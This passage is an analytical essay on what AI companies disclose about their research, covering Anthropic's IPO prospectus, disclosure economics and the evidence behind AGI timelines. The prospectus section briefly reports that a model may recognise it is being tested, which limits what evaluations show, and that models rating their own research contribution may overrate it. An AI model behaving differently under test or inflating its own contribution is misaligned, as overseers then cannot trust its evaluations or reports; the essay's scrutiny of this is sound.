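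Leonis, whose report 新浪科技 reprinted, compares neolabs to biotechnology companies because both spend years on research before anyone knows whether the central idea works. But a biotechnology company runs clinical trials in phases with defined endpoints, and investors can revalue it after each phase. Investors in neolabs get only scattered signals. Leonis finds that they look instead at who founded the company, who has joined it and who else wants to invest, so enthusiasm in one round becomes a reason to pay more in the next.

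If that is right, a high valuation adds little evidence beyond the founders' reputations, which the public already knows. Investors could ask neolabs for something like a trial phase, in which they agree on a result the system should achieve by a certain date and on what it would mean if the system failed. The companies could do this privately, without revealing their architecture to competitors. Some may already have done so, but outsiders have no way to know.

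### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus. Under American securities law, the prospectus must include what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and the company is liable for serious errors and omissions.

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft filing for its initial public offering on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and made the filing public in October. Its shares began trading on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Nvidia, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

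CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, used about 38 pages for its own. Anthropic warns that if its models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that progress could also go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

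An earlier draft is more informative about how well Anthropic understands its own models. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company wrote that training can give a model abilities nobody expected, and that the company might discover them only after customers start using the model. It also conceded that a model may be aware that it is being tested, which significantly limits what the tests can show. Anthropic knows the architecture, data and weights, yet it tells investors it may not know what a model can do. This supports Pachocki's view that AI is "grown more than designed", and it comes from a competitor with a legal duty to be accurate.

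CBS News and Boston 25 News both went through the risk factors, and neither reports anything about Claude's architecture. This isn't surprising, since the law doesn't require a company to reveal a valuable trade secret in order to sell shares. Investors estimating next year's profits also need the price of computing power more than the number of layers in a network.

The prospectus does contain a research thesis. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei's essay describes a similar feedback loop, but the prospectus presents it as something the business depends on. This also makes Anthropic's system cards more useful to investors, because they can show progress towards the main goal in the prospectus.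 The card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers.

thezvi is less impressed by the warnings. In his view the document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and plays down the danger. Readers of the press coverage, which led with the threat to humanity, might have got the opposite impression.

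The most concrete new information is financial. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate its total revenue would take about 13 years to match those commitments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one contract with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

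Anthropic must therefore expect to grow a great deal, and these commitments are better evidence of its expectations than an essay, because it will lose a great deal of money if it is wrong. But they show only that Anthropic expects customers to want far more of Claude's work. That could happen with models that are extremely useful but still fall short of a Nobel laureate in most fields. The contract with Amazon runs until 2036, which fits short and long timelines to powerful AI about equally well.

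The passages of Anthropic's prospectus that reporters have quoted give no date for powerful AI, and the company had a legal reason to leave one out. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they include suitable warnings. That protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. Amodei can write in an essay that powerful AI may be one or two years away, but the same sentence in the prospectus could have supported a shareholder lawsuit if it turned out to be wrong.

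Ordinary shareholders will not be able to force Anthropic to disclose more. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that say they aim to build AGI, listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Both had already released the weights of leading models, so investors could look up the architecture without a prospectus. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, with 32 billion active, and MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion, with about 46 billion active.

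The prospectuses were more useful for showing research costs. Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, more than eight times its revenue. MiniMax lost about $512 million in the first nine months of that year on revenue of about $53 million. Neither company seems to have given investors a date for AGI.

MiniMax's shares roughly doubled on their first day of trading. A company can evidently publish a model's full design and still attract investors, at least when it trails the leaders and competes on price.

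### Who gets to know what

The table shows what a company must disclose if it sells a leading model in Europe and the United States. The last column covers disclosures to investors by companies listed in the United States. "Voluntary" means none of the laws described above requires the disclosure.

| Item | To the public | To regulators | To investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | Voluntary | EU AI Office, on request | Voluntary |
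| Training data | Summary (EU) | More detail, on request (EU) | Related legal risks |
| Training computation | Voluntary | Notice above 10²⁵ FLOP; amount on request (EU) | Major spending and contracts, in dollars |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries, with redactions (California; New York from 2027) | Also covers internal use of models (California) | Risk factors |
| Serious safety incidents | Voluntary | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York from 2027); also in the EU | If important to the business |
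| Unsolved research problems and order of work | Voluntary | Voluntary | General research risks |
| Expected dates for new capabilities | Voluntary | Estimates for the next risk tier, from signatories of the EU code | Voluntary |

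## What can be inferred when a company does not disclose

SSI has not published its architecture, its milestones or what result it would count as failure, and the law does not require a company without a product to do so. The more often companies with good plans would also keep quiet, the less SSI's silence suggests that it has no workable plan, and such companies could have several respectable reasons for not publishing.

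### The arguments for and against secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed most of these reasons in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when Google, Facebook and Microsoft still regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. He mainly asked whether openness would be good for the world, which may differ from what is good for the company.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that rivals would copy the work, and OpenAI cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's architecture. Bostrom gives several reasons a company might still benefit from publishing. Copying takes time and effort, so the discoverer has a head start even if it publishes everything. It may also own something that the discovery makes more valuable. For example, a mining company can profit from a new technique that its rivals also use if it lets the company reach ore it already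 owns. Talented researchers also like to work where they can publish, because publications build their reputations.

Economists have long worried that companies will do less research if they can't profit from it. Bostrom thinks this might happen if a rule or custom pushed every company to publish, but he thinks a single company choosing to be open would probably speed up research overall.

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more recent case for openness in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that AI development is so competitive that releasing any one model gives away little advantage over the next best. This is a good argument for a company like Meta that earns its money from advertising, but it is less persuasive for one that sells access to its models, because customers may be paying mostly for a lead of a few months.

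Another reason for secrecy is that openness could make AI more dangerous. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of an advanced system is finished. A company with a nine-month lead could do this work and still be first. If sharing its algorithms had cut its lead to two months, it would have to skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it.

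Outsiders can't help make a system safe if they can't study it. Bostrom points out that they can't help make it more capable either, so the two effects might cancel out. But he suspects safety gains more from outside help, because developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

Secrecy also concentrates power. Krakovna (2016) reports in *Clopen AI* that many people feared letting a few create AGI and choose its values. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits, but he doubts that a world with many AI systems would be safer. Systems built from the same open code might all have the same flaw.

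Overall, Bostrom thinks that openness about science and code would probably increase the risk of catastrophe in the final stages of a race. Earlier openness does less harm, because the information would have spread by the final stages anyway. A company could therefore start open and close later, as OpenAI roughly did between 2015 and 2023, but then nobody could rely on early openness as a promise to keep sharing.

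Companies also cite security. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. This risk justifies protecting the weights far more than it justifies hiding the number of layers. Zuckerberg replied in 2024 that determined spies could steal closed models anyway, which seems a better argument for improving security than for releasing the models. By July 2025 he was more cautious about openness, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

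All these reasons have some merit, but a company with no good ideas can give them too. Claiming that its research is too dangerous to publish can even make the company look good. The stated reasons therefore do little to distinguish a sound plan from an empty one, and it is more useful to ask which companies would choose not to disclose.

### Why silence can be damning

Economists have studied this question since about 1980, mostly for sellers and listed companies. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because the buyer will open the box later. If the seller claims "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller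 with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

Silence counts against a seller because the better sellers disclose, which lowers the average quality of those who stay silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer will treat each of them as a 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose as well. This continues until everyone above 2.0 has disclosed. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman and Paul Milgrom published similar results in the same year.

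If AGI companies were like this, we should assume SSI's plan was the worst possible. But the result holds only if disclosure is free, buyers can check it, and the seller knows the truth and wants a higher price.

### Adding a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper *Discretionary Disclosure* drops the assumption that disclosure is free. The cost might be an audit fee, or the business a company loses when its rivals learn something useful. The paper predicts that companies above some level of quality disclose and the rest stay silent.

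Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and disclosure costs c. Let t be the quality at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it gets t − c. If it stays silent, buyers treat it like all the other silent companies, whose qualities run from 0 to t and average t/2. So

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

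| Cost of disclosure, c | Companies that stay silent | Average quality of silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | Those below 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Those below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.1, silence is still a bad sign, because it puts a company in the bottom fifth for quality. At 0.5, even the best company stays silent, so observers learn nothing from its silence. Smith's general rule is that no company discloses once the cost reaches the difference between the best possible quality and the average.

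In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, Zhu notes that information may become less sensitive as it ages, which lowers the threshold for disclosing it. This fits xAI's practice of releasing the weights of Grok models it has already replaced. It also means that silence about a three-year-old experiment suggests worse results than silence about one from last month. But Zhu notes that a manager may also delay disclosing bad news while waiting for good news to offset it.

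Companies would be better off, on average, if they could all commit to silence in advance. The average price buyers pay equals average quality whether or not companies disclose, so companies as a group lose whatever they spend on disclosure. In the example where disclosure costs 0.1, four-fifths of companies disclose, so the average loss is 0.08 per company. Because silence can be a prior commitment, it matters when a company stopped disclosing. A company that chose secrecy at its founding, before it had any results, reveals little by keeping to that policy. But if a company has reported its progress every six months and suddenly stops, the obvious guess is that its latest result was poor.

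### Companies that don't know how good they are

Ronald Dye proposed in 1985 that a manager may instead be silent because they have no information to disclose and can't prove it. Managers who withhold bad news can then look the same as those with no information, so they get the "benefit of doubt" (Duke University lecture notes, 2025).

If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure has no cost, and half of all companies don't know their own quality, Smith's version of the model gives a threshold of about 0.41. Informed companies below that stay silent. Buyers can't tell these companies, which average about 0.2, from the uninformed ones, which average 0.5, so they value any silent company at 0.41, slightly below average. If only a tenth of companies are uninformed, buyers value a silent company at 0.24, about half the average.

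AGI research seems closer to the first case than the second. A founder knows which experiments have worked, but may have little idea whether the method will still work with a thousand times as much computing power. Smith says the model also covers managers who know the truth but can't prove it, and those who don't care about the price. All three descriptions could fit a founder who sincerely believes in an untested idea and has already raised enough money.

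### Whether people are sceptical enough

The models assume that buyers reason correctly about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing, and a receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when their guess is accurate and senders earn more when the guess is high, so by Grossman's reasoning receivers should take silence to mean 1.

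Senders revealed the good numbers and withheld the bad ones. They tended to withhold more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and on average these expectations were accurate. Many receivers guessed that the hidden numbers were higher than they were. This happened mainly when players didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses.

A receiver in the disclosure game can play dozens of rounds in an afternoon, but an investor who backs a secretive AGI company may wait years to learn what it was hiding, and will see only a few cases in a career. This lack of feedback is a reason to expect investors to be too trusting, but it doesn't prove that they are. In the game, disclosure had no downside and the sender always knew the number. When disclosure could hurt a company and its founders are unsure how good their approach is, investors may be right to interpret silence leniently.

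### How far belief should fall

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a number:

P(sound | silent) = P(silent | sound) × P(sound) / P(silent)

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 100 companies say they are building AGI, and 20 of them have a sound plan. Of the 80 without one, 72 (90%) publish nothing about how they will build it.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a sound plan, and that 80% of those companies and 90% of the rest publish nothing. Of the 88 silent companies, 16 would have a sound plan, or about 18%. That is close to the 20% we would have estimated without knowing whether a company had published, so a company's silence barely changes the estimate.

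If only 30% of the sound companies stay silent, 6 of the 78 silent companies are sound. Learning that a company is silent then lowers the chance that it is sound to about 8%, less than half of what it was before.

Knowing that nearly every hopeless company is silent about its plans isn't enough to conclude that a silent company is hopeless. We also need to know how often sound companies stay silent.

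The same figures show what a company could gain by disclosing. In both cases, 8 companies without a sound plan publish something anyway. In the first case, 4 companies with a sound plan also publish, so a company that discloses has a 4 in 12 chance (33%) of having a sound plan. In the second case, 14 do, which raises the chance to 14 in 22 (64%). Disclosure is persuasive when most companies with sound plans disclose and few of the others can imitate them.

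Two silences from the same company count as separate evidence only if the company decided on each separately. Suppose the 80% figure describes silence about architecture and the 30% figure describes silence about milestones. Applying Bayes' rule for each in turn would lower belief from 20% to about 7%. But if the company forbids its staff to discuss anything at all, one policy explains both silences, and the second adds little to the first.

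The starting figure, here 20%, also often matters more than the adjustment. Someone who starts at 60% because the founders have an outstanding record would end up at about 57% in the first case and 33% in the second.

### Where AGI companies don't fit the models

These models describe sellers who can prove their claims. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't check, partly because "best" is so vague. A research thesis is also hard to check. If SSI announced that its method generalises as well as people do, outsiders couldn't verify this from the announcement and would have little reason to treat SSI differently. A company with a sound thesis therefore has less reason to disclose it when it can't prove that the thesis is sound.

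In the models, companies also disclose in order to get a better price. But neolabs have raised billions of dollars without telling the public how their systems will work. Some may have shown investors their evidence in private, as SSI apparently did with Nvidia. Such a company already gets the reward for good research, so publishing it would bring only disadvantages. Others may have raised the money on their founders' names, without needing any evidence. In both cases, public silence is a poor guide to the quality of a company's research.

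Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs every company the same amount, but good news can affect rivals in different ways. Smith distinguishes two cases. If a company reports progress that is specific to itself, rivals may give up or cut back, so it has good reason to publicize the news. If the news suggests that the whole market is promising, rivals will invest more, so the company should keep quiet. News of an AGI breakthrough could have either effect. A rival might decide that it can't catch up, or it might learn that an approach it had dismissed works and move staff to it.

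In some models, companies with the best results stay silent. Smith's lecture summarises a 1990 paper by Alfred Wagenhofer in which very good news may provoke someone to act against the company, for instance by entering its market. In some outcomes of that model, companies disclose only moderately good results, and those with the best and worst results say nothing. AGI companies have an additional reason to stay silent because, as Bostrom notes, openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project. A lab that was close to AGI might therefore disclose less than one making ordinary progress.

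### Costly and cheap disclosures

How much can be inferred from nondisclosure therefore depends on what the company withholds. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. The architecture of a leading model is a clear example, since a competitor who knew it could save months of experiments. Many sound companies would keep it secret, so withholding it is weak evidence against a company.

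A company can publish a milestone without revealing how it plans to reach it. For example, SSI could say, "By December 2027 our system will learn an unfamiliar computer game from no more examples than a person needs." It could add that it will give up its method if the system still needs a hundred times as many examples as a person, without revealing any more about that method.

Bostrom separates the same two kinds of openness for a different reason. He thinks society could plan better if it knew about AI projects' plans and capabilities, and that this wouldn't require detailed technical information. But he warns that openness about capabilities and expected progress might, in some models, make a race worse. Disclosing milestones therefore has some downside, though far less than disclosing a design.

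| What the company withholds | What a rival would gain from it | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture or recipe of its leading model | Months of research | Very little |
| Design of a model it has replaced | Less each year | Slightly more |
| Unsolved problems | Perhaps a hint about where to look | Some doubt, unless the hint is valuable |
| Milestones stated as abilities | A sense of its pace | More doubt |
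| A result that would count as failure | Almost nothing | The most doubt |

Promising a milestone would be informative because investors and staff may leave if the company misses it, and that risk falls mainly on companies that expect to miss. Grossman applies a similar idea to products whose quality is hard to describe. A buyer can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but can easily tell whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty. Offering one costs the maker of a good car little but is ruinous for the maker of a bad one.

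The comparison is imperfect because the chance of a breakdown in Grossman's model depends only on the quality of the product, whereas a good research team can miss a target because its chips arrive late or the problem turns out to be harder than expected. A sound company might reasonably refuse to guarantee a result by a certain month, but it could publish a probability, such as a 70% chance of passing a test by December. If it gave that probability for each of ten tests and passed only two, outsiders would know that its forecasts were too optimistic and could discount its date for AGI.

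Another difficulty is that hardly any company makes such promises. SSI, Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs have not named a result that would make them abandon their approach. Neither have OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their models do very well in outside tests. Perhaps none of these companies has a plan detailed enough for a result to show that it has failed, in which case the starting figure of 20% is too high for all of them. Or perhaps sound companies don't name such a result because nobody expects them to. Either way, the lack of a stated failure condition is a poor way to tell one company from another at present, even though one would be easy to publish.

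A company's silence could become more informative if a few respected companies began to disclose. For example, publishing pre-training perplexity each year would show a company's rate of progress without revealing most of what produced it. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic each did this, the next-best company would have to explain why it hadn't, or readers might assume its results were worse than they were.

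## How dates for AGI are derived, and which of them depend on architecture

Whether a company's undisclosed architecture weakens its date for AGI depends on how the company arrived at the date. Some dates extend a measured trend, some are targets for a defined milestone, and others are guesses about when someone will find a missing idea. To assess a trend, outsiders need the measurements and a reason to think the trend will continue. To assess a target, they need a precise definition and a test that someone outside the company has checked. If the date depends on a new idea, they can assess little except the design and any early results.

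### Extending METR's time horizon

Forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the probability of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

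*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it would take

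log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

That takes 15 months at four months per doubling, which gives May 2027, or 27 months at seven, which gives May 2028. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many layers Claude has.

The starting point is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, and that METR had to guess how long a person would take on many of them. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

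OpenAI's experience with its own agents suggests a lower starting point. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from the company, estimates how often the agents complete researchers' tasks on their own. In October they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours. The table shows how much the starting point matters.

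| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, best estimate: 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, low end: 5.3 hours | 5.0 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| Opus 4.6, high end: 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's research tasks in October 2026: about 3 hours | 5.8 | September 2028 | Early 2030 |

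A model with a one-month horizon would not necessarily be AGI by any of the companies' definitions. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that performance on such unrealistic tasks is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. For example, a program scores every task, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few tasks.

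OpenAI's figures support Witkin's point about the level of ability, but they also show rapid growth. In March, its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are twice as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and finds that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is compatible with the growth at 50%, because he uses a stricter success rate and a shorter period, but it means that a date for AI that works reliably should be later than the dates in the table.

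METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. An AI system would need this kind of judgment to automate research, so dates for automated research extrapolated from coding tasks are probably too early.

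### How the shape of the trend affects the date

A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to distrust the overall trend since 2019. It is less of a problem for the recent pace, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and all gains since then have been above the 2-to-30-minute range.

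Even a small change in the doubling time matters over several years. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 15 months to a one-month horizon shrink only to about 13. But the time for all future doublings together is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 40 months

so the horizon would become infinite in mid-2029. With a constant doubling time of four months, it would be about 12,000 hours by then, or six working years. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that goes to infinity. It also declined to fit a curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. The measurements therefore can't tell us how close the ceiling is, if there is one. For that we need to know something about what is driving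 the improvement.

### What OpenAI's perplexity curve adds

OpenAI published some of this information on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports how well successive base models (models that have been pre-trained but not trained further) predict the next token in text from OpenAI's internal codebase that was kept out of their training data. He gives the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming it is a natural logarithm, it can be converted into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean).

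| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. METR's time horizon kept doubling over the same period. Most of OpenAI's progress must therefore have come from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, which fits Pachocki's warning that chain-of-thought reasoning adds a great deal of ability without lowering perplexity. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pre-training improved quickly again.

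The curve suggests that OpenAI had two sources of improvement in 2026, and the company could show this without publishing any details of its architecture. This bears on whether the trend will last, since a sceptic in 2025 could have argued that OpenAI was getting all its gains from one recent method and would soon exhaust it.

The curve has its own weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may have affected the scores, and thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Scores from different companies are also difficult to compare. Microsoft's score is comparable only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and Microsoft uses the same tokens. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI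 Safety Limits*.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because nobody knows how much of the text is inherently unpredictable. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes over a third of the error that any model could remove. If the floor is 0.3, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring large gains in ability, but an outsider can't tell how close a model is to the floor.

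He also admits he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI might be able to predict when it will reach that range, much as it predicted GPT-4's loss, but that wouldn't give it a date for AGI. Pachocki does say that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. His evidence is an analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems. As he notes, deep learning relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power, so a similar burst of ideas might take longer to produce better models.

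### OpenAI's research intern and its researcher

OpenAI's best-known dates are targets for automating its own research. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation recorded 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work. It also reports that researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had more computing power, and that agents still did little high-level planning.

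None of these figures measures how often an agent finishes a task that takes several days. In the November update's main findings, the longest tasks with a reported success rate take four to eight hours, and agents completed only 35% of them on their own. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that over the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successful tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI can still say that it met its target, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. A stricter definition, such as 50% success without help on three-day tasks, would have given a different result.

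OpenAI's November update, based on its own measurements, is more useful than the September announcement because it also shows where agents do badly. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year at that rate. This usage shows that researchers find the agents useful, but TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* cautions that more research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster.

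The target for 2028 is vaguer. OpenAI wants a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A system that proposed one useful experiment might satisfy that wording. Outsiders could check the target in 2028 without knowing the architecture, but OpenAI would have to say now which projects the system must complete, how much help it may have and who will judge the results.

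METR has tried a small public test of this kind. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved about 1.5% and 1%. Both have newer successors, so the result is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current models.

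### Anthropic's index and METR's investigation

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the index could be too high if they overrate AI's contribution. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but the rest takes as long as before, research can't go more than a third faster.

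METR made a more independent check, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published a redacted report on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change.

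Employees gave a much higher number. Those with access to the most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two results could both be right. If AI made half of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

Self-reports are weak evidence, however, and METR gathered these from informal polls and interviews.

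According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. METR's estimate goes further than Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, which reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing.

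The redactions matter even more for forecasting. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic also removed that analysis. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has sped up, and they can rely on METR's account for most of the cause, but they can't check whether the process is about to run short of computing power or of good problems for AI to work on. For a date that depends on AI speeding up AI research, this omission is more serious than the omission of Claude's layer count.

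### Dates that wait on a new idea

In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and that it could take much longer. Both estimates depend on when somebody solves the problems the two men have named, rather than on extrapolating a trend. For Sutskever the problem is poor generalisation, and for LeCun it is planning with a learned world model.

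Such dates don't necessarily get closer as time passes. If the chance of finding the missing idea is 7% each year, the chance of finding it within ten years is about even. After five years without success, the chance of finding it within the next ten years is still about even. A researcher could therefore honestly say "about ten years" every year for decades. Only new information about the problem should change the estimate, and for an outsider that information would be a design, an experiment, or at least a clear account of what failed.

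Even so, FutureSearch has forecast when each of six neolabs will first have a frontier model, defined as one of the top five on a recognised index. If a company releases nothing, credible reporting and independent expert assessment could count instead. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the computing power figures are median forecasts for the end of 2028.

| Company | Median date for a frontier model | Range | Computing power (gigawatts) |
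|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 |
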